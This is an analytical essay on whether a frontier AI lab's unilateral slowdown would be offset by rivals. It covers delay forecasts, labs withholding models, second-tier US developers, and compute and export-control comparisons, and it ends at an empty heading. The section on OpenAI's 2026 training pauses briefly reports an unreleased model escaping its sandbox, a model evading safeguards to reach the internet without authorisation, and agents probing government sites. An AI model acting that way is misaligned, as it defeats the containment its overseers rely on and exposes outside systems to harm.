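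In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei instead expects continuing smaller-scale research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

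The two statements may be compatible. Amodei is probably describing when the next model will be ready, while the forecast is about capabilities that may arrive several models later. By then, six extra weeks of experiments could have improved training methods enough to recover most of the lost time.

Lifland points out that Anthropic is not stopping its research and development, and this alone could make the delay small even if the company had no competitors. The small number is therefore not proof that rivals would fill the gap. In the earlier formula, Anthropic's own delay *d* is only a few days, so nobody has time to replace the company.

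It is unclear whether the estimate of two to three days accounts for a rival taking over. Lifland links to an example scenario, for a longer waiting period, that includes a US "Leading lab" and a second developer that appears to be Chinese. The forecasting model can therefore represent more than one developer, but the estimate may not include a rival.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later, and the delays accumulate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. All the estimates in the table assume that the waiting period stays in force while AI takes over more and more of AI research.

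| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
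| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation that assumed no progress during the waits. He supposed that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, which gave a total delay of 84 days (six waits of 14 days).

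These figures may explain why Anthropic, acting on its own, adopted only the short version. The US labs are a few months apart, so a leader could accept a 37-day delay and perhaps stay in front, but it could easily lose the lead with a delay of 126 days. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. His objection is moral and would stand even if competitors could fully replace the company's work.

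### Models that labs held back

Several labs have slowed down or withheld a model on their own, beginning with the chatbots of 2022. Google let only a limited group of testers use its chatbot, LaMDA. Anthropic finished training its first version of Claude that summer and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within four months both Google and Anthropic had opened chatbots to outside users.

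In one respect Anthropic was clearly replaceable here, since its restraint kept such chatbots from the public for only a few months. But ChatGPT's success made Google hurry and drew enormous investment into the field, so the assumption that rivals keep a constant speed was badly wrong. Anthropic's restraint had delayed this acceleration until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, from the public because the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. About 40 organisations got access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and Anthropic expanded the group to about 150 on 2 June, according to Fudan University.

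A rival caught up almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored about the same as Anthropic's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index measures general ability, so similar scores don't prove that GPT-5.5 Pro was as good at hacking. OpenAI must also have begun work on its model long before Anthropic's decision, so it did not build the model in response.

Anthropic did not slow its research in this case either. On 9 June, a week after expanding access to Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public. The episode shows that one lab can withhold a level of ability from the public only briefly when its rivals are close. Even a few weeks can be valuable if people use them well, and here software companies had a chance to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

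OpenAI's pauses in 2026 come closer to the situation in the calculation, because they affected training. In August, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment OpenAI was running it in. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that it was also slowing the release of new models.

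In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Lotz attributes the September delay to a model that got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) says the decision came as reports of agents going rogue increased.

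OpenAI may have cancelled a release at the same time, but the evidence is weak. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a small newsletter's summary of other reports, describes a launch the company abandoned after its researchers found serious risks. This could be a garbled account of the training pause.

Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI held back. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The replaceability argument predicts this, but Anthropic was probably developing most of these models before OpenAI paused, so the releases don't show that it sped up to take advantage of the pause.

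Soon afterwards Anthropic delayed its own training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, neither company lost ground to the other, even without an agreement. The calculation treats each lab's decision as independent, but labs with similar models tend to discover similar dangers at about the same time, so when one has a good reason to slow down, its nearest rival may soon have the same reason.

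### Restraint as an example

Even if a lab's own slowdown delays the frontier by only a few weeks, it could achieve more by changing what other labs and governments do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes him as saying, "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". Amodei writes that, "almost without fail", rivals then become much more interested in the practice.

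The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but notes that candidates want to appear a good fit for Anthropic, so they may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also thinks Anthropic's efforts to stay in front encourage other companies to race. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

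Adopting a safety practice while continuing to compete is much easier than slowing down. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. It got little response from the industry and released Fable 5 five days after the call. This was a poor test of leading by example because Anthropic had only proposed a pause.

The public response was stronger in the autumn, after Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to act. At a September staff meeting, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, according to Siddiqui. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They described a similar step for OpenAI's next flagship model and proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal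 safety efforts*). But OpenAI had already paused twice, so it was hardly following Anthropic's lead.

One lab's restraint might also make rules easier to pass, because legislators can see that a company is able to comply. The best evidence is that Anthropic unilaterally committed to outside evaluators in September, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps for the whole industry, as Amodei points out. This order fits his theory, but the White House had plenty of other reasons to act after AI agents broke into computer systems over the summer. There is no comparable example yet involving limits on the pace of research.

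A pause could also show other companies that they would survive one. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when it announced the training delay, and they rose 15.9% that day, ABC News reports. Many things can move a share price, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. OpenAI had more demand than it could serve in September, less than a month after its August pause. Both delays were short, and both companies already had strong products on sale, so it is unknown how customers and investors would react to a year-long pause.

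In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way for a frontier lab to set an example without giving up the race. The lab would stop research on more capable models, move the people doing it to alignment and product work, and resume if other labs did not follow. In the three-lab example, A could pause for six weeks and still return two weeks ahead of B, so it would risk little unless B sped up.

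Irving sees this as difficult because the lab must judge whether others are following, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. In the example, A would have to decide within two months, but B might need longer than that to agree to a pause, let alone prove that it had stopped.

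## Whether second-tier US developers could take over

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all slowed down and other American companies did not, the delay would last until the next-best developer caught up. In August 2026 the closest American candidates were SpaceX's xAI unit and Meta, both seven to eight months behind the US trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three leading labs hold every record in Epoch AI's data since GPT-4 in March 2023, so the history of xAI and Meta is evidence of how well they catch up, but little evidence of whether they could carry the frontier forward.

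The boundary between the tiers is unclear, though. Google's highest-scoring public model that August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored only one point above xAI's Grok 4.6. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the company may have had a stronger model it hadn't released. But Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes Google's position as shaky after setbacks with Gemini and the departure of top researchers, including its chief scientist. An agreement among the three leading labs might therefore leave out two companies about as capable as one of the labs in it.

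### xAI: fast to arrive, slower since

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In December 2024 its Grok-2 scored slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then six months old. In July 2025, little more than two years after xAI's founding, Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the best US model, less than two months behind the trend. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 topped the Artificial Analysis index, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI.

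Chips contributed a lot to xAI's progress. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 Nvidia processors in a former factory in Memphis in about four months, and it has since built a second, larger site nearby. Musk later merged xAI into SpaceX, so it also has a wealthy parent company.

Yet xAI could not hold its position. Four weeks after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored three points higher. Over the 13 months from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, xAI gained 9 points while the best US score rose by 15. This was likely in part because xAI was running small models. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), the model behind Grok on Musk's social network X still had only 0.5 trillion parameters in June, a third as many as the new model behind Grok 4.5. Staff turnover probably hurt too, since about half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

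Coding was another weakness, which Musk tried to fix with an acquisition. Axios reports that SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Grok 4.5 was trained partly on data from Cursor.

How far this brought xAI depends on the test. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below Claude Opus 5. On the ECI the same model was 6.3 points behind the leader, or about seven months behind the trend. (Epoch's 90% range for the score corresponds to a lag of anywhere from five to more than eight months.)

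Artificial Analysis has since moved its index to harder tests, and Grok 4.6 did badly on them. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* lists a score of 31, against a median of 43 for models in its price class. Some of those models are newer, and scores on the old and new indexes aren't comparable. Still, the individual results suggest that the August score overstated the model's ability. Grok 4.6 solved 88% of the tasks in one version of a command-line test and 17% in a much harder later version.

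Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. SpaceX credited the model's gains to a new base model and to harder, longer training tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX chose and ran these tests itself, so they are weak evidence that the lag has shrunk.

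### Meta: rich, and for a year nowhere

Meta's record suggests that money and chips are not enough. In July 2024, its largest Llama 3.1 model was one point below the best US score. Nine months later, with far more chips, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and was 11.6 points behind, or about ten months of progress. The Decoder describes the disappointing test results and internal accusations that Meta had manipulated benchmarks. According to Fortune (2026), a former Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test questions.

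A shortage of computing power doesn't explain this. DeepSeek had a fraction of Meta's chips, yet its R1 model scored almost seven points above Maverick. R1 was a reasoning model and Maverick was not, although OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 seven months before Maverick. Meta's later figures also suggest that its methods were at fault. According to VentureBeat, Meta says that Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, reached its reasoning ability with less than a tenth of Maverick's compute.

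Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by starting again. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Meta had little to show for this for most of a year. By spring 2026, nearly nineteen months had passed since a US lab first exceeded Maverick's score.

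Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, ended that drought. It scored 19.5 points above Maverick and was about six months behind the US trend. It beat its rivals on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta admitted in a technical post quoted by Fortune that the model still had gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks. Those skills matter most for automating AI research.

Meta has roughly held that position since. Muse Spark 1.2, from August, was 7.6 months behind. A Meta employee told Axios that month that the company still felt behind the frontier labs in both its models and how it develops them.

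Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published in October, describes the model as the next step up in scale and the best available at personal and professional tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an outside test of 50 professional tax assignments, gives some support to the claim about professional tasks. Muse Wonder passed on 6% of its attempts, against 5% for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while three Claude models passed on 9% to 11%. With pass rates this low, the differences between the Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI models mean very little, and tax work is a narrow field.

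### Are money and chips enough?

The ECI scores of the two companies' main models show how differently they reached about the same place.

| Developer | Model | Release in Epoch's data | ECI | Points behind the best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 |
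| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 5.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 8.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Meta fell badly behind with Llama 4 despite its enormous resources. But it recovered only ten months after the Scale AI deal, and xAI's rise from nothing was almost as impressive. A company with this much money and this many chips can apparently get to within about half a year of the frontier even after a serious setback, if it is willing to replace the people and methods that failed.

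Getting from there to the frontier seems to be a different problem. After their strongest releases, both companies improved by only about 8 points a year, while the frontier rose by 14. The xAI figure depends on the starting model, because Grok 4 was unusually strong for its time. Counting from Grok 3 gives almost 13 points a year. Even so, neither company has closed the remaining gap of a few months and kept it closed.

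Perhaps this is because a follower can recover quickly by adopting methods others have already proved, but then runs out of methods to adopt. Meta made its big jump with reasoning methods that had been public for more than a year.

A more flattering explanation for the slow progress is that xAI and Meta were aiming for low prices rather than the most capable models. Zuckerberg described the goal in July as strong models "at very low cost", and Axios found both companies competing hard on price. It quotes an investment strategist who thinks a developer can succeed without the most capable model. If this explanation is right, xAI and Meta could speed up by spending more on their largest models. They may already be doing so, since scaling01 wrote in July that both were working on models with 10 trillion parameters, more than six times the size of Grok 4.5.

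### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

The other American giants have the means to compete but have mostly left frontier models to their partners.

Microsoft owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, but until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. It set up a superintelligence team only after that restriction ended, so the team started late. Microsoft had trained its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, on only about 15,000 Nvidia processors. The newest Microsoft model in Epoch's data is Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, so there is no estimate of Microsoft's lag behind the frontier in late 2026 to compare with other developers'.

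Amazon is in much the same position. It designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and has built huge clusters of them, largely for Anthropic. Epoch's latest score for an Amazon model is also from December 2024, when Amazon Nova Pro was almost 13 points behind the best US model. That gap was larger than Meta's with Llama 4, but the score is too old to show where Amazon stands now.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 18.6 points below the best US model and was nearly sixteen months behind the trend. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and could keep as many as it liked, but it would give up the sales of those chips. It gives its models away so that customers will build on its hardware, and a serious attempt to reach the frontier would mean competing with its biggest customers.

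Meta's experience suggests that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could not use their chips to build a frontier model within a few months. Meta already had a large research group and years of practice, and its overhaul still took most of a year to produce a model six months behind the frontier. Microsoft or Amazon would do well to finish in a year, and by then xAI or Meta would probably have passed the paused labs.

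### The start-ups

Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, is the only well-funded newcomer with a score. It released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Inkling-Small scored higher, at 150.2, which is about the level of GPT-5 from August 2025. That puts the company 11 months behind the US trend and well ahead of Nvidia, a respectable start for a firm less than a year and a half old.

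Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. He intended to build superintelligence without selling lesser products first, so outsiders have had nothing to test. Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. Neither company had a model in Epoch's data by August 2026.

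These sums pay for good researchers and a medium-sized cluster, but Meta spent several times as much on its stake in Scale AI alone. The start-ups also rent their chips, so they depend on the same cloud companies that supply the leading labs. A newcomer could still find an important idea first, but it would need a larger company's chips to carry the frontier forward, so the most likely outcome is a partnership or an acquisition.

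### Ties to the labs that slow down

Most of these companies would lose something if the leading labs slowed. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and both earn money by running the labs' models in their data centers. Their losses would depend on the kind of slowdown. Parrack suggests capping the computing power that labs spend on research while they continue serving customers. The cloud companies would then keep most of that income and have little reason to build a replacement for their partners. If the labs instead cut their spending on chips sharply, the cloud companies would have spare capacity to use or rent out, and xAI and Meta would be obvious customers.

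Extra chips would speed up second-tier developers' research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run all their experiments in parallel. By the same relationship, doubling a company's research chips would speed up its research by about 40%.

Engineers at rival companies also use the leading labs' coding models. SpaceX now owns Cursor, a business built on those models that has long offered Claude and GPT to its users, so some of the data that improved Grok may record work those models did. Models already on sale would remain available in a slowdown but would stop improving, and xAI and Meta would have to rely on Grok and Muse to speed up their research any further. They would also no longer be able to use the leaders' new releases as a guide to which ideas work.

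### A promise from Musk, or a law

Musk publicly backed pacing in September 2026. If he kept SpaceX to the same limits as the leading labs, Meta would be the next American company in line. Meta was one ECI point behind xAI in August, so Musk's cooperation would add about a month to the delay. Cooperation from second-tier American developers would add much more only if Meta also joined, because the next company, Thinking Machines, is several months behind Meta.

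A rule binding all US developers would close this route. How much time it would add depends on China, and judging by the August scores, it would add little at first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored slightly higher than Grok 4.6, so a Chinese lab might have reached the paused frontier before any second-tier American one. The rule would matter more after that, because SpaceX and Meta have no export controls limiting their chips and are better placed than Chinese labs to keep advancing without a leader to follow.

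### How many months it would buy

In August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points behind the frontier. If the three leading labs had stopped completely then, xAI would have needed a little over five months to catch up at the frontier's usual speed of 14 points a year, or nine months at its own slower speed since Grok 4.

Unreleased models would lengthen the wait, by four months or more if they were as far ahead of public models as Anthropic's may have been in early 2026. Chips and researchers from the paused labs would shorten it. If xAI doubled its research chips, for example, the range of five to nine months would fall to about four to six. These effects work against each other and are hard to measure, so six to nine months is a reasonable estimate if the three firms stopped completely.

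The delay would then depend on how fast the new leader improved. If xAI or Meta could sustain 14 points a year, the frontier would stay about half a year behind schedule. If they kept to 8 or 9 points a year, the delay would keep growing and reach about fifteen months two years after the stop.

If the three labs slowed to half speed instead of stopping, and xAI advanced at 14 points a year, xAI would pass them after about eleven months. The frontier would then be a little over five months behind where it would otherwise have been, the same delay as after a complete stop. But if xAI continued at its recent pace, the leading labs could slow by nearly 40% without xAI gaining on them.

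## Who controls clusters large enough to train a frontier model

SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data center, so a lack of chips would not stop a second-tier US developer from taking over after a slowdown. The largest known sites in China have about a fourteenth of that capacity, and some of the best hardware Chinese labs use is abroad, where a US rule of November 2026 could cut off their access. The Gulf states and Europe are also planning large clusters, but they need American chips to fill them.

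### How to count a cluster

A training cluster is a group of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. In pretraining, each group of chips takes a slice of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and start on the next slice. They repeat this many thousands of times, and a slow connection delays all of them.

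Because chips differ so much in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts usually divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

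Outsiders can estimate a site's power more easily than they can count its chips, but Huawei's chips do much less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which draws roughly 130 kilowatts, provides nearly 1,400 per megawatt.

The compute that goes into a training run is

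*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* their peak speed, *u* the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and large runs reach perhaps 40% of the peak.

The leading labs don't publish their training compute. Outside estimates are about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's data, training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 to 5 a year. If that trend has continued, the largest runs of December 2026 use 4 to 5 × 10^27 operations. Completing 4 × 10^27 operations in six months would require about 640,000 H100s, which is far more computing power than any known site outside the United States has.

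### Countries, sites and developers

The American lead over China depends on whether one compares the two countries' total compute, their largest sites, or the compute available to a single developer.

| Comparison | US advantage over China |
|---|---|
| All AI chips in the country | 6 to 10 times |
| Largest known site | about 14 times |
| One leading lab against its counterpart | about 3.5 times |

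Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 for the national totals is near the top of the range. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of AI computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. The highest figure, 10 to 1, comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

Chip counts provide a rough check on published US-to-China compute ratios. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which would therefore be about 2 million. Longterm Wiki puts the world total at more than 15 million. If the US still held the 77% share given by RAND, it had about 11.5 million, almost six times as many as China. The ratio would be almost 9 to 1 without the smuggled chips, and about 4 to 1 with Epoch's highest smuggling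 estimate, 1.6 million. Published ratios may therefore differ partly because people count undeclared chips differently.

The American lead has probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That matches China's entire stock at the end of 2025. A ratio of 9 to 1 is therefore plausible for late 2026, even counting smuggled chips.

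A single developer can use only a small part of its country's chips. A US group toured 14 Chinese AI organisations in the spring, and the Chinese business site Huxiu published its findings in *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026). The article estimates that more than half of China's computing power goes to running models for users of products such as the chatbot Doubao. Dozens of developers share the rest.

Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That is much lower than his ratio for the two countries as a whole, presumably because many more American companies share the US total. The gap with US labs is wider for China's start-ups. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

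### A three-month run at Horinger

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure Huawei's Horinger campus. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to calculate the power of the equipment inside. They excluded one zone because it had so little cooling. The remaining four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the buildings were already running. From Huawei's sales figures, they inferred that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

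That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.1 million, about 14 times as many. In three months at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, close to what the trend implies for a frontier model.

The same run at Horinger would take 14 × 3 = 42 months, or three and a half years, though uncertainty in the chip count means it could take anywhere from two years to nearly eight. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If Huawei could add the new chips to a run already under way, the run would finish in about two and a half years, but the model would still be badly out of date by then.

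A developer would instead train a smaller model for three months, with a fourteenth of the compute. At the usual growth rate, frontier training runs were that size about 20 months earlier. Horinger could therefore support a respectable model, but not one trained at the scale of the current frontier.

Using several sites would shorten the run. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites, Huawei's in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab belonging to the data-center company VNET, probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three worked together with no loss of efficiency, the run would take about 14 months. Shortening it further would require pooling much of the country's hardware. If half of China's 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were serving users, the other half had slightly less total computing power than Colossus 2.

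Distance makes it inefficient to pool clusters at different sites. A model with a trillion parameters produces roughly two terabytes of changes at each step, which would take about 16 seconds to send over a connection carrying a trillion bits a second. Developers can greatly reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before exchanging results, but the sites' copies of the model then diverge, and the model learns less from the same amount of computing.

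The later stage of training, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable results, is easier to split between sites because copies of the model can attempt different tasks at each one and send back only their results. As this stage takes up more of the total compute, scattered clusters become less of a handicap.

China has invested in connecting its data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from an infrastructure company, describes a network across 40 cities that is supposedly 98% as efficient as a single site. Nobody appears to have shown this for a frontier-sized training run. Such a run would also require the sites' different owners and customers to give up their capacity for months.

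### Large clusters outside the leading labs

In the United States, AI developers often train on clusters that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, while Google, SpaceX and Meta own much of what they use. If OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down, long contracts would limit how quickly the cloud companies could rent the chips to a rival.

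The table lists the most important clusters outside the three leading labs, along with one in the Gulf that OpenAI will help operate. Planned sizes come from the developers' announcements.

| Cluster | Owner | Main users | Size | Needs a US export licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | xAI | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | No |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 1 gigawatt planned | No |
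| Horinger, China | Huawei | Probably a wide range of customers | 81,000 H100-equivalents | No, Chinese chips |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | 200 megawatts planned at first, 1 gigawatt later | Yes |
| Mistral's site near Paris | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips planned | Not at present |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC, a public European body | European researchers and companies | about 24,000 H100-equivalents | Not at present |
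| EU AI gigafactories | Public-private consortia | European developers and researchers | about 100,000 chips each planned | Not at present |

Meta and SpaceX are the only followers on this list with clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Meta is also building Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana that it plans to expand to as much as 5 gigawatts over several years.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, but the US government decides how many American chips they get. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each approval equals about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger. Stargate UAE should eventually be much larger, but it would mostly add to the capacity of an American lab because OpenAI and Oracle will run it. To pass the US frontier during a pause,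 an Emirati or Saudi developer would need a large share of the local hardware and further US licences.

Europe's clusters are too small for a frontier run. Mistral's planned site near Paris would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as Horinger. Mistral is also planning a site in Sweden. JUPITER is one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, but it has only about 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and many scientific projects share it. If each of the gigafactories had 100,000 B300-class chips, it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Horinger. A run of 4 × 10^27 operations would still take each one about 15 months.

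European buyers don't currently need a licence for these chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A US government that wanted to hold back European AI could introduce a similar rule, though this would anger allies and reduce Nvidia's sales.

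### Chinese computing abroad

Export controls originally covered the chips themselves, so a Chinese lab could not legally import Nvidia's best processors but could rent time on processors in Malaysia or Singapore. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and gives priority to overseas providers. Alibaba has reportedly used Nvidia chips that another company operated on its behalf in the Malaysian state of Johor.

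Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. This became possible after May 2025, when the US government said it would not enforce the worldwide licensing rule (Quartz, 2026). A year later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed licences to buy through subsidiaries abroad. That left rental as the main legal route.

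A new rule closed much of that route on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

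The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a Chinese lab can't stay below the threshold by splitting a training run between linked sites. Splitting a run between unlinked sites would be difficult.

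The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American companies. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing future chip supplies, though this matters less to operators who never intend to buy American chips again. Some of the rule's details could change, because the government is accepting comments until 19 January and Morrison Foerster considers several of its legal claims contestable.

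Losing all overseas access could slow Moonshot considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if that happens. Faisal says its next model, Kimi K4, could come out as late as mid-2027. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's progress would fall from nearly 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about 7. That estimate is pessimistic, because Moonshot might get a bigger improvement from each release by working on it for longer.

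Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but American safeguards against distillation had already put the work behind schedule. The chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

American developers may gain access to computing power that Chinese labs lose. The Business Times reports that Asian data center operators have begun to look for US clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour. Other things could have lowered the price, but the drop made it slightly cheaper for American companies to rent more chips.

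### What Huawei and SMIC can make

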